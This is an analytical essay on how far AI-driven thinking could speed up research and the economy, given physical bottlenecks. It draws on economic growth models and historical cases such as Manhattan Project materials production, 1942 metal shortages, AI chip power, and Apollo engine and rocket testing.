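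Crash programs often had trouble getting the second half of that gain. Extra money can pay for technicians and equipment, but it can't make an animal respond sooner to a vaccine. Where all that remains is waiting that money can't shorten, 1.5 is the better estimate.

The gains are much larger when AI also takes over tasks from people. If infinitely capable machines do 25 percent of the tasks that researchers now do, the maximum speed-up is fourfold, and at 90 percent it is 225-fold. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half of researchers' tasks. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

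The figure of 225 rests on the generous assumption that every machine in the laboratory, including the centrifuges and particle accelerators, becomes infinitely productive along with the AI. Elsewhere in the paper, Jones supposes that AI can do only half of the tasks that machines do. Under that assumption, his formula gives a ceiling of 18 in the 90 percent case, instead of 225. If money can't speed up the remaining tasks, the ceiling falls to about 4.

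The evidence for a value near −1 comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found a negative value in every field and about −1 in the median one. The study compared people with one another, so it supports a claim about machines only by analogy. Jones adds that his computer takes a minute to solve a large statistical problem that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor. Computers removed one bottleneck, but economists still had to find good questions and good data.

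Jones takes his question from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whose October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* said people should study "the marginal returns to intelligence". Amodei listed what could hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed at which cells, hardware and people work, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expected intelligence to get around many of these over time, but never the laws of physics. In terms of the production function, he expected ρ to start low and rise as researchers found new methods.

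Amodei pictured millions of AI systems working 10 to 100 times as fast as people, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Jones calculates that if his parameter is −1 and more than half of human research tasks need something other than a computer, this workforce would speed up research less than tenfold. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Jones describes research with its present tasks, while Amodei hopes AI would change what those tasks are. Jones also points out that a far smaller gain would still matter a great deal. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would be about 50 times today's after 150 years.

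### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones, who proposed the distinction between the short run and the long run, has since applied similar reasoning to economic growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti describe the economy as a set of essential tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, far below 1. Each task is a "weak link" because even unlimited output of the other tasks cannot make up for a shortage of it. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

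The size of the gain depends heavily on this assumption. If AI became infinitely productive at the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20 percent, because the other two-thirds would hold it back. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would rise by 50 percent, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. Under the original assumption, if machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of all tasks but could never do the other 5 percent, output would rise about 3.6-fold and then grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks.

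Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth. Machines improve much faster than people do at any given task, so most of the benefit came from handing more tasks to machines. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones uses computers as an example. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

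Jones and Tonetti then project growth in an economy where machines gradually take over tasks in production and research. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, economic growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes mathematically infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even this explosion takes decades, because machines must first take over the last weak links.

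An AI system that could do nearly all cognitive work would take over human tasks much faster than any earlier machine, since one system could learn thousands of jobs at once. The two cases may therefore assume too slow a pace. In the business case, machines at first take over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and at that pace people would still do half of those tasks after 41 years. In the computer case, the rate starts at about 4 percent, and at that pace people would still do half after 17 years. Both rates are historical, and Jones and Tonetti obtained them by asking ChatGPT to judge when each of a long list of tasks became automated.

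The model also suits whole economies better than research. In it, research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so laboratories automate only as fast as the economy does. Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to resist automation, such as running a kindergarten and comforting a patient with dementia, which slow down the economy but not a chemistry laboratory. Their list also includes rewiring an old building, and laboratories do need electricians. The model is a strong argument that the last few tasks matter, but a much weaker guide to how many decades it will take to reach them.

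### The calculation behind a century in a decade

The forecast of a century of progress in a decade rests on a production function too, but one in which physical inputs at first play no part. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write the growth rate of technology as

g = k·S^0.75·A^(−2.4)

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and k is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers who duplicate one another's work. It means that 100 times the effort in a year produces about 32 times the progress. The exponent −2.4 reflects the fact that ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

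With these exponents, steady growth in technology equals 0.75/2.4 times the growth in research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, which gives 1.25 percent. A century in a decade means ten times that rate, and the required effort follows in two steps:

1. To make progress ten times as fast immediately, effort must jump by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times.
2. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4. Over ten years this multiplies it by about 29.

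The product is roughly 620. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that without the sudden jump at the start, effort has to double about every year, or grow about a thousandfold over the decade.

They compare this with how much AI research effort might grow in the decade after AI matches the combined research ability of people. In their conservative case, companies can no longer increase the computation used to train models, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and other gains slow by about 30 percent. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, and the decade brings more than 300 years' worth of technological progress. A few paragraphs later, the paper gives a ten-billion-fold increase for this case, but that does not match its own table, and fivefold annual growth over ten years gives about ten million.

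To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in AI effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a thousandfold margin in the conservative case. They justify the increase in a footnote with the formula S = C^0.7·P^0.3, taking the 0.7 from labor's share of research spending. If physical inputs (P) stay fixed, a 620-fold rise in S requires C to rise by a factor of 620^(1/0.7), or about 9,800, which is close to the paper's 10,000.

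This formula is the constant-elasticity function with ρ = 0, so it has no ceiling. Enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment, and a fixed multiplier fairly represents how much extra thinking that takes, but this is not true when ρ is negative. With the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and fixed physical inputs, the required increase in thinking changes as follows.

| ρ | Growth in thinking needed for a 620-fold rise in research effort | Allowance for physical inputs |
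|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,800-fold | 16-fold |
| −0.1 | 82,000-fold | 130-fold |
| −0.15 | 1.7-million-fold | 2,800-fold |
| −0.2 | No amount is enough (ceiling 412) | None is large enough |
| −1 | No amount is enough (ceiling 3.3) | None is large enough |

The ten million in the conservative case is enough if ρ is above about −0.16. Between about −0.19 and −0.16, more thinking would be needed, and below about −0.19 no amount would be enough. Most of the published estimates that Davidson reports are below −0.19. They come from other parts of the economy and may not describe research, but if they do, the forecast fails even with a tenfold allowance.

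At ρ = −0.2, quadrupling the world's laboratories, machines and technicians would cut the required growth in thinking to about 600,000-fold, well within the conservative case. At ρ = −1, these physical inputs would have to grow at least 186-fold, no matter how much thinking increased. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect heavy investment in equipment, and eventually robots that build more robots. If ρ is strongly negative, their forecast depends on that industrial growth as much as on AI.

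They raise a similar doubt themselves in another footnote, crediting the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers might first do the work that is easy to split up, until almost nothing is left except experiments that must be done one after another. The footnote models this by making progress depend on the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Starting from 1.5 percent a year, ten million times the effort gives 19.6 percent, only a little above the 15 percent that would count as ten times faster. This calculation doesn't allow for ideas becoming harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear on this model. In a discussion that Epoch AI published, a speaker named Phil similarly objects that the standard growth models put no hard limit on how much research can run in parallel, so progress speeds up without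 bound as the number of researchers grows.

Their remaining defense is that total progress averages over all fields, so fast ones can make up for slow ones. Benjamin Jones disagrees, describing a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the economy. Suppose AI makes one of two equally important fields 20 times faster and leaves the other unchanged. An ordinary average gives 10.5 times the progress, enough for a century of progress in a decade. The harmonic average, which matches Amdahl's law, gives 1.9 times.

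Which average to use depends on whether more output from the fast field can replace what the slow one would have produced. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that average rates of progress do not translate directly into productivity, since a sector that becomes very efficient can shrink as a share of the economy. American farming employed a large part of the workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1 percent of national income. Further gains in farming therefore add little to the total, and cheaper food cannot replace a cure for a disease.

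## Materials output

In the production functions in the previous section, physical inputs are a single quantity that limits the pace of research from day to day. A program that needs a fixed amount of a scarce material faces a simpler limit, because it can't finish until it has accumulated that amount.

Suppose a device needs M kilograms of the material. The plant starts on date S and makes r kilograms a day, and each batch takes another L days to reach the people who will use it. The earliest finish date is

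T = S + L + M/r

If output changes over time, the number of days the plant takes to produce a total of M replaces M/r. Extra thinking can bring the date forward by making S earlier, increasing r, or reducing M or L.

At a constant 100 grams a day, a plant would take 600 days to make the 60 kilograms needed for a device. Real plants usually improve, and if daily output rises by 1 gram each day, the plant will have made 100t + t²/2 grams after t days, which reaches 60,000 on day 261. The table shows how much various changes would help.

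| Change | Device has its material on day | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 261 | 0 |
| Start the plant 30 days earlier | 231 | 30 |
| Double the starting rate to 200 grams a day | 200 | 61 |
| Double the improvement to 2 grams a day, every day | 200 | 61 |
| Halve the material the device needs | 165 | 96 |

Halving the material needed for the first device from 60 to 30 kilograms shortens the wait by only 37 percent, because the plant takes 165 days to produce the first 30 kilograms and 96 days to produce the next 30. A second plant that takes 300 days to build would not shorten the wait, whatever its size, because the first plant produces all 60 kilograms in 261 days.

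### Uranium from Oak Ridge

In the Manhattan Project, M was 64 kilograms of enriched uranium for Little Boy, or 6.2 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project* puts the cost of building and running the plants that produced these materials at over 80 percent of the project's total. Everything else, including weapon design at Los Alamos, accounted for less than a fifth.

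Oak Ridge used three methods to enrich uranium. Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, sent beams of charged uranium through magnetic fields, which bend the path of the lighter U-235 slightly more. K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. S-50, the thermal diffusion plant, separated the isotopes in a liquid uranium compound by placing it between a hot surface and a cold one.

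Builders broke ground for the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge on 18 February 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history. Oak Ridge finished shipping Little Boy's uranium 880 days later. In the first 597 of those days it shipped 2.6 kilograms, or 4 percent of what the bomb needed. About two thirds of the time therefore went into building the plants and getting them to work, and Oak Ridge made nearly all the uranium in the last third.

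General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, wanted the first of Y-12's "racetracks", ovals of magnets and vacuum tanks, running by 1 July 1943. It started that autumn and failed. Tanks leaked and shifted under the pull of the magnets, welds broke, operators made mistakes, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut the racetrack down on 15 December. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A second stage of smaller racetracks opened in March but separated its beams so poorly that engineers had to redesign it.

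K-25 had a worse problem, which was the lack of a good enough barrier. Work on its main building began in September 1943, before anyone could make one, and there still wasn't one at the start of 1944. According to the Department of Energy, most of K-25's troubles ended in March 1945. By then the operators were running the three plants as a chain, a plan Groves had developed in stages as each plant fell short of its original purpose.

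According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, S-50 raised the share of U-235 from the natural 0.7 percent to as much as 0.9 percent; K-25 raised it to 1.1 percent, then to 7 and 23 percent as more of the plant opened; and Y-12 raised it as high as 90 percent. A Y-12 machine handled a roughly fixed weight of uranium a day, so the U-235 it collected was roughly proportional to the share in its feed. Feed at 0.9 percent would give about 1.3 times as much U-235 as natural uranium, and feed at 7 percent about ten times as much.

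Wellerstein's reconstruction shows the effect on shipments to Los Alamos.

| Date | Enriched uranium shipped so far (kg) | Share of one Little Boy | Average rate since the previous date (grams a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1944 | 2.6 | 4% | |
| 19 November 1944 | 5.4 | 8% | 65 |
| 4 March 1945 | 26.4 | 41% | 200 |
| 25 March 1945 | 31.9 | 50% | 262 |
| 22 April 1945 | 38.7 | 60% | 241 |
| 20 May 1945 | 44.6 | 70% | 212 |
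| 17 July 1945 | 64.3 | 100% | 340 |
| 12 August 1945 | 80.8 | 126% | 632 |

The gun design was finished in February 1945, between 139 and 166 days before its uranium was available. The shortage may have caused a longer delay than that. The Department of Energy notes that Oak Ridge was not sending enough enriched uranium for the laboratory's experiments until around March 1945. Designers who knew that the uranium for the bomb itself would not arrive before summer also had little reason to finish sooner.

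After the war the same plants, with additions, produced enriched uranium much faster. In December 1945 Oak Ridge shipped about 1,850 grams a day, a rate that would have supplied enough for a Little Boy bomb in 35 days.

### Plutonium from Hanford

Hanford's reactors exposed uranium metal to neutrons, which turned some of the common isotope, U-238, into plutonium. The project's engineers first favored cooling the reactors with helium. Then the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that a reactor would have more neutrons to spare than expected, which made water cooling feasible even though water absorbs some of them. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, chose water in late February 1943.

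The first reactor started in September 1944, about 19 months later. Its chain reaction produced xenon, which absorbs neutrons and interfered with the reaction. The Department of Energy puts the resulting delay at several months. The second reactor started in December. The first plutonium left for Los Alamos in early February 1945, and the third reactor started that month.

Wellerstein estimates that Hanford produced 0.8 kilograms of plutonium in April 1945, 6.9 in May, 5.2 in June, 6.6 in July and 12.6 in August. These figures are rough because he read them off a barely legible graph. They imply that output rose about ninefold from April to May, while the Department of Energy reports a fivefold rise.

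Los Alamos had received about 6.4 kilograms of plutonium by 30 May and 12.5 by 27 June, roughly enough for two bombs. It still had to turn the material into finished cores, but the first test of the plutonium bomb was not until 16 July. By midsummer, then, plutonium supply was probably no longer the main limit on that bomb, while uranium supply was still the main limit on the uranium bomb.

### How much of the wait was a physical floor

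The laws of physics alone explain almost none of the wait for uranium. One Little Boy needed 8,300 kilograms of natural uranium, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. The thermodynamic minimum work to separate that much at room temperature into the bomb's uranium and a depleted remainder is about 0.7 kilowatt-hours by the standard formula, which an electric kettle uses in under half an hour. By the end of the war, the Oak Ridge site was consuming a seventh of the electricity generated in the United States.

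Each enrichment method has its own, much higher floor. The two kinds of molecule in K-25's gas differ in weight by less than 1 percent, so one pass through a perfect barrier multiplies the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by at most 1.0043. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent U-235 requires raising that ratio about 1,250-fold, which takes at least 1,660 successive passes. A better barrier can't reduce that number, but a different method can, such as the centrifuge that the planners cancelled in November 1942. The long chain also meant that gaseous diffusion would yield no enriched uranium until the whole plant was running, which is partly why James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the project, backed the electromagnetic method.

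For plutonium, the minimum time depends on the reactor's power. A reactor of this kind makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so one bomb needs roughly 7,000 megawatt-days. More reactors or more cooling water shorten the wait. But Groves warned in a memorandum reproduced in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* (Dannen, 2015) that faster production at Hanford created more of an unwanted isotope, which could set off the bomb too early and weaken the blast.

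The irradiated uranium then has to cool. The plan for the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge allowed several weeks under water for the radioactivity to fall. Nobody can speed up radioactive decay, but cooling time is part of L in the formula. It delays the first batch by weeks but hardly delays later batches, because they cool while the reactor irradiates the next load.

Some of L came from logistics. Hanford packed its plutonium once a week and sent it by truck, a 36-hour trip, and Wellerstein finds a gap of about ten days between production there and the Los Alamos inventory. More frequent shipments by air would have shortened this gap.

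### What better thinking could have changed

Y-12's false start is the clearest case of lost time. If the first racetracks had worked on schedule and every later shipment had come four months earlier, Little Boy's uranium would have been complete in mid-March 1945, within weeks of the bomb's design being finished. This estimate is optimistic because Y-12's later output depended on feed from other plants, which had their own delays.

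The Department of Energy blames Y-12's failures partly on the decision to skip a pilot plant. A pilot plant would have exposed the faults, but building and running one would have taken time. More careful design might have replaced part of that work. Engineers could have calculated the magnets' pull on the tanks and insisted on clean oil, but they would have had more trouble predicting every bad weld and operator error.

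At one point Y-12 was short of cognitive labor, because its designers could not produce blueprints as fast as the builders needed them. It was also short of electronic tubes, generators and skilled workers. The Department of Energy considers the equipment shortages to have been the most serious threat to Groves's deadline.

The S-50 thermal diffusion plant is a better example of a missed idea. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing thermal diffusion for the Navy, and senior officials heard about it in the summer of 1942. They decided it would take too long, and a review in early 1943 ruled it out as a replacement for gaseous diffusion. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested a more modest use, supplying Y-12 with slightly enriched feed. Groves's advisers quickly agreed, and he gave a contractor 90 days to bring a plant into operation with 2,142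 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's own plant.

Anyone who knew the details of both projects could have had the idea a year earlier. But President Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, and Groves was not up to date on the Navy's research. A much smarter staff might also have missed the idea under the same rules.

Better theory might also have led to bigger plants sooner. In the second half of 1942, physicists doubled their estimate of the material a bomb would need, and in July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much as earlier estimates. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12, five months after construction began. Theorists had been working from inconsistent experimental results, so having more theorists would not necessarily have produced the right figure earlier.

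Once the plants were running, using less material per bomb would have saved the most time. Oak Ridge had shipped half of Little Boy's uranium by 25 March 1945, so a bomb that needed half as much uranium would have had its material 114 days sooner. More efficient cores were possible, such as the mixed core Groves considered in his memorandum.

Better operation helped throughout. The company that ran Y-12 improved its maintenance and chemistry, and Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, worked out a complicated schedule for passing uranium between the three plants. New construction came too late to help, because the additional diffusion plant and Y-12 building that Groves proposed in early 1945 were due by February 1946, six months after Hiroshima.

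### Steel, copper and aluminum in 1942

The bomb project ran short of materials despite its high priority. Y-12's magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury and used it for the coils instead. Other programs had no such reserve, and in 1942 they were competing for the same steel, copper and aluminum.

When several projects share a material, the r in each project's formula is only its share of total output, so starting more projects than the supply can support delays some of them without speeding up any. Suppose two ships each need 1,000 tons of steel and the mills deliver 1,000 tons a month. If the yards build one ship at a time, the first has its steel after one month and the second after two. If they split the deliveries, both ships wait two months.

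By the summer of 1942, American industry was short of materials. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of wartime administration, reports that scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines closed briefly when materials stopped arriving. According to HistoryNet, military buyers signed contracts for far more than manufacturers could make with the available materials, and manufacturers exaggerated their needs to get a bigger share. The government tried ranking contracts by priority, but Rockoff explains that big producers could pass their high ratings on to subcontractors, so too much work soon had high ratings for them to be useful.

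The War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of industrial mobilization, had a small Planning Committee led by the economist Robert Nathan. The committee's chief analyst was Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics. Kuznets and Nathan used the new methods of measuring national output to argue that the first war plans were infeasible (Edelstein 2001, *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*). The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record the committee's dispute with the military.

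In October 1942, the 1943 goal for munitions and war construction was $97 billion, including work left over from 1942. Kuznets estimated that $75 billion was feasible. Aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies accounted for $49 billion of the goal, so if those stayed fixed, everything else had to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion. Separate estimates also showed metal shortages, with copper 26 percent short of requirements and aluminum 14 percent short.

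Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, objected that the Army would have to recalculate its whole supply program, although he admitted that the 1942 goals would probably slip by three months. He had earlier proposed putting production under a board that reported to the military chiefs, but the War Production Board's chairman, Donald Nelson, had rejected the idea.

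In October Nelson told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that industry could not meet their program, and suggested moving some deliveries into 1944. On 26 November the Chiefs cut their 1943 requirements from $92.9 billion to $80.1 billion. This was still more than Kuznets thought possible, and he noted that the hardest programs to fulfill, including aircraft, had shrunk relatively little.

The committee had been recommending an adjustment since 17 March, more than eight months before the cut. Its economists had worked out the main point early, and most of the remaining delay came from persuading people who disagreed about strategy and about who should run the war economy. Better analysis might have persuaded some of them sooner, but extra cognitive labor shortens this kind of delay only a little.

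The Board divided up the metals through the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each military agency an allotment of steel, copper and aluminum and let it sign only contracts that fitted within that allotment. Historians have praised the plan, but Rockoff is doubtful. By the time it took effect in 1943, the aluminum shortage was over, and steel and copper output rose only modestly. The Civilian Production Administration's minutes also show that in November 1942 the committee attributed a lag in munitions output to poor scheduling, not a shortage of materials.

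Better engineering could have produced more from the same metal. The committee received a report that the makers of 22 types of aircraft engine wasted 73 percent of the steel they used. Waste was similar among companies making the same model, which suggests that the designs and methods caused more of it than careless work did.

### Power for AI chips

AI research also relies on a stock, the chips that train and run the models, and those chips need electricity. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that an Apollo-sized national project would buy more computing power with each year's money than with the last. The project would own 58 percent of its eventual computing power by the end of 2026 and buy the other 42 percent in 2027. Much of the stock would therefore arrive near the end, as Little Boy's uranium did.

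They also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, by the end of 2027. Running them all would take 7.4 gigawatts, compared with the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. A large power station usually takes five years, so a project that ordered one in 2026 would not have it until about 2031, long after it had its chips.

If the project took new gas-fired capacity instead, as Berg and Ho suggest, it would need 7.4 of the 8.8 gigawatts scheduled for 2027, or 84 percent. Much of that capacity was going to data centers anyway, but whoever lost it would have to wait for more, as some war programs did in 1942. Berg and Ho put the cost of the generating capacity at about $8 billion, so money would hardly matter. They also cite a gas-plant program in Egypt as evidence that plants can be built much faster than usual.

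Better chip design could reduce the power needed. Berg and Ho assume that each year's chips use electricity 40 percent more efficiently than the previous year's. At that pace, a power station that took five years to build could support 5.4 times as much computing with the chips available when it opened as with those available when construction began. AI that improved chip design faster would raise that figure, but only as fast as factories could make the new chips.

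## Testing and unknown failures

Once a separation plant is running well, its operators can estimate when they will have enough material. Engineers testing a new device find it harder to predict when they will finish, because a bad result may force them to redesign it.

Some tests measure a quantity that the designers already know they need, while others expose a failure that nobody had thought to look for. Los Alamos needed a test of the first kind in the spring of 1944, to find out how often the atoms in reactor-made plutonium split on their own. The physicist Emilio Segrè measured the rate, and it was so high that a plutonium gun bomb would have started reacting before its two pieces had come together. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun that July.

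Thinking can replace a measurement when a theory connects the unknown quantity to known ones, though no theory in 1944 could have supplied Segrè's number. Failures nobody has thought of are harder to find by thinking. A simulation includes only the effects its writers put into it, so rerunning it will not reveal one they left out. Engineers can try to list more things that might go wrong, but the list grows fast. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 161,700 groups of three. A physical test exercises all these combinations at once, but only under the conditions of that test.

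### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that sent Apollo's astronauts to the Moon. In each engine, an injector, a metal plate about a meter across, sprayed kerosene and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber. With many injector designs, the burning set off pressure waves that spun around the chamber about 500 times a second. This combustion instability could destroy the engine.

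Rocketdyne, the company that made the F-1, began with injectors based on those of smaller engines. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, count 44 full-scale tests of these early injectors between January 1959 and May 1960, of which 20 became unstable spontaneously. Injectors scaled up from the smaller H-1 engine also failed, which NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023) attributes to too many things changing at once, including the pressure and width of the chamber. On 28 June 1962 instability destroyed a whole engine, and by the end of January 1963 Rocketdyne had lost two more.

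Wernher von Braun, who ran the NASA center responsible for the rocket, wrote to headquarters in November 1962 that ten years of research had not produced an adequate understanding of the problem. Without rules for designing a stable injector, the industry had adopted "almost a completely empirical approach", and a cure for one engine seldom worked on another.

Oefelein and Yang report about 3,200 full-scale tests during the F-1's development. About 2,000 of them were part of Project First, an all-out effort from October 1962 to September 1966 to cure the instability. The engineers tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal dividers that stand out from the injector's face and break up the spinning waves. More than 90 percent of the Project First tests used two versions of one hole pattern with a single baffle layout, so the engineers spent most of the project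 refining a design they had already picked.

Theory guided some of the refinements. Work at Princeton had suggested that fuel burning close to the injector strengthened the waves. Rocketdyne enlarged the fuel holes so that the fuel came out more slowly, in larger drops that burned farther down the chamber. An injector of a type that had never recovered from a disturbance now recovered in 0.18 seconds on average. But with the larger holes the waves sometimes died away and then came back, and later changes caused a persistent buzz.

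Other parts of the engine also had unexpected problems. The turbopump, which fed propellants to the chamber, failed 11 times during development, and nine of those failures were explosions. After Rocketdyne had delivered a number of engines, longer test runs showed that the joints holding the injector's copper rings were coming apart.

The most useful idea was to disturb the engine on purpose instead of waiting for instability to appear. Rocketdyne set off a small bomb inside the chamber soon after the engine reached full thrust and timed how long the engine took to settle down, so every firing gave information about stability. Without the bomb, if instability occurs in one firing in 100, a team that fires the engine 100 times still has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it. The team would need 299 firings without instability to be 95 percent sure that the true rate is below 1 in 100. NASA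 credits the bomb method with replacing hundreds of tests.

In early tests the waves lasted more than 1.6 seconds. The final injector, which NASA approved in January 1965, damped them in less than a tenth of a second. According to NASA, 65 F-1 engines then flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without any instability. That record alone could only show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 4.5 percent of engines would become unstable, so the bomb tests are much stronger evidence that the fix worked. But Rocketdyne's William Brennan admitted in 1967 that nobody completely understood the causes. In 1993 Oefelein and Yang still considered full-scale tests the largest and most reliable source of information for designers.

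Even at 150 seconds each, as long as the engines burned in flight, 2,000 firings in Project First would have taken about three and a half days in total. The rest of the four years went into making injectors, preparing test stands, studying the results and deciding what to try next. Better thinking could have reduced the number of tests and shortened the analysis and planning, but it would have done less to help machinists drill each new injector faster.

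### Flying every stage at once

Engineers have traditionally tested multistage rockets by adding one working stage at a time. Von Braun's team planned to launch the first Saturn V with only its bottom stage working and dummies on top. The second launch would add a working second stage. George Mueller, who took over NASA's human spaceflight office in September 1963, concluded that with this approach NASA would not land on the Moon by its deadline, the end of 1969. In his memo of 31 October, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller 1963), he proposed flying every stage live, with a complete spacecraft, from the first launch. Astronauts could fly after two successful flights, although the official schedule would still put them on the seventh.

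Mueller's proposal for an "all-up" test, which would fly the complete rocket from the start, shocked von Braun's senior staff, who had lived through many failed launches of earlier rockets. Neither side could prove its case, but von Braun decided to share the risk. Cost was a strong motive because Congress was pressing NASA to spend less. Testing partial rockets would also have required workers to refit the launch site between flights.

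The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967, about ten months later than Mueller had planned. Some of the delay came from ordinary manufacturing faults. Inspectors found about 80 flawed welds in one second stage, then similar flaws in the one already stacked for launch, so workers had to take the rocket apart. A countdown rehearsal that should have taken about a week took three. But the flight succeeded, and engineers learned from one launch what they would have learned from four under the old plan.

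On the second flight, in April 1968, two of the five engines in the second stage shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart in orbit. Engineers traced the trouble to small fuel lines that had vibrated until they broke, and to a wiring mistake that shut down a healthy engine along with the damaged one. In ground tests, air had condensed on the cold lines and damped the vibration, but in space there was no air to condense. Engineers could have worked this out from elementary physics, but they had no reason to ask how those lines would behave in a vacuum rather than any of thousands of other parts. A far larger staff, or AI systems that checked every part for differences between the ground and space, might have caught the problem with the fuel lines.

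Engineers reproduced the failure in a vacuum chamber, replaced the lines, and put astronauts on the third flight, which circled the Moon in December 1968. An editor's introduction to Mueller's memo estimates that all-up testing saved at least several months. By a rough calculation, three extra flights, at the two or three months between launches in Mueller's schedule, would have added six to nine months and pushed the July 1969 landing into 1970. The Independent quotes a NASA history that also concludes the landing would have missed the deadline without all-up testing.

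Mueller removed steps from the critical path but did not speed up the remaining ones. His idea needed little analysis, and he brought it from the Air Force's missile programs, which had already tried it. NASA had lacked someone willing to take the risk.

### Implosion and Trinity

After the plutonium gun failed, Los Alamos turned to implosion, in which a shell of high explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Explosions spread outward, so the designers had to shape the charges to send a single smooth wave inward and fire 32 detonators at almost the same instant. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (Brown and Borovina, 2021) says that in the spring of 1944 nobody knew how to do this in practice. The laboratory also had no significant quantity of plutonium to test.

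Calculation replaced some of the missing experiments. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, describes how the laboratory simulated implosions on IBM punched-card machines, following the shock wave through the explosive and the core in small time steps. The machines could not handle the boundaries between materials, so staff with desk calculators worked out those steps. The first simulation took three months. The operators then color-coded the cards so that two or three problems could run at once, which did much to cut the time to about three weeks. Designers used the simulations to compare configurations of the bomb, which helped them choose one to model in detail and then build.

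Los Alamos still needed physical tests. From late 1944 the laboratory ran hundreds of experiments to learn how materials flow in an implosion. On 7 May 1945 its scientists rehearsed the full test with about 100 tons of TNT. A stray electrical signal set off the charge a quarter of a second early, and they lost some of the data. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), the rehearsal still let them calibrate their instruments.

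On 14 July, two days before the real test, Los Alamos scientists fired a copy of the bomb without plutonium. Good explosive castings were so scarce that George Kistiakowsky, the head of the explosives division, had spent most of a night drilling into flawed ones and filling their air pockets. The first analysis suggested that the implosion would be too weak. Hans Bethe rechecked the data within hours and concluded that the bomb would probably work.

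Trinity, the full test, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. The explosion, now officially estimated at 21,000 tons of TNT, was larger than many of the scientists had expected. The physicist Norman Ramsey had reportedly bet that the yield would be zero. Because the bomb worked, the test supplied measurements and confidence rather than a list of repairs, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would work. Kenneth Bainbridge, the test director, explained that the step from partial experiments and theory to a complete bomb was enormous, and that a dud dropped on Japan might have given the enemy a large amount of plutonium.

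The uranium bomb needed no such test, because its designers already trusted the component tests and critical-mass experiments that Carr describes. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* says that the staff also ran many trials of bombs that had almost every part except the uranium. According to OSTI, Trinity's success with the more complicated design reassured them about the simpler one.

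Replacing the material used in a test would also have taken longer for the uranium bomb than for the plutonium bomb. At July's rate of output, Hanford could replace Trinity's plutonium in about a month. On Wellerstein's shipment figures, Oak Ridge would have needed about 100 days from mid-July to make uranium for a second Little Boy, so a full test would have postponed the bomb until late October. The scientists avoided that wait by choosing a design simple enough to trust without a full test, but it was less efficient, using about ten times as much material as the implosion bomb.

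### The argument that thinking replaces experiments

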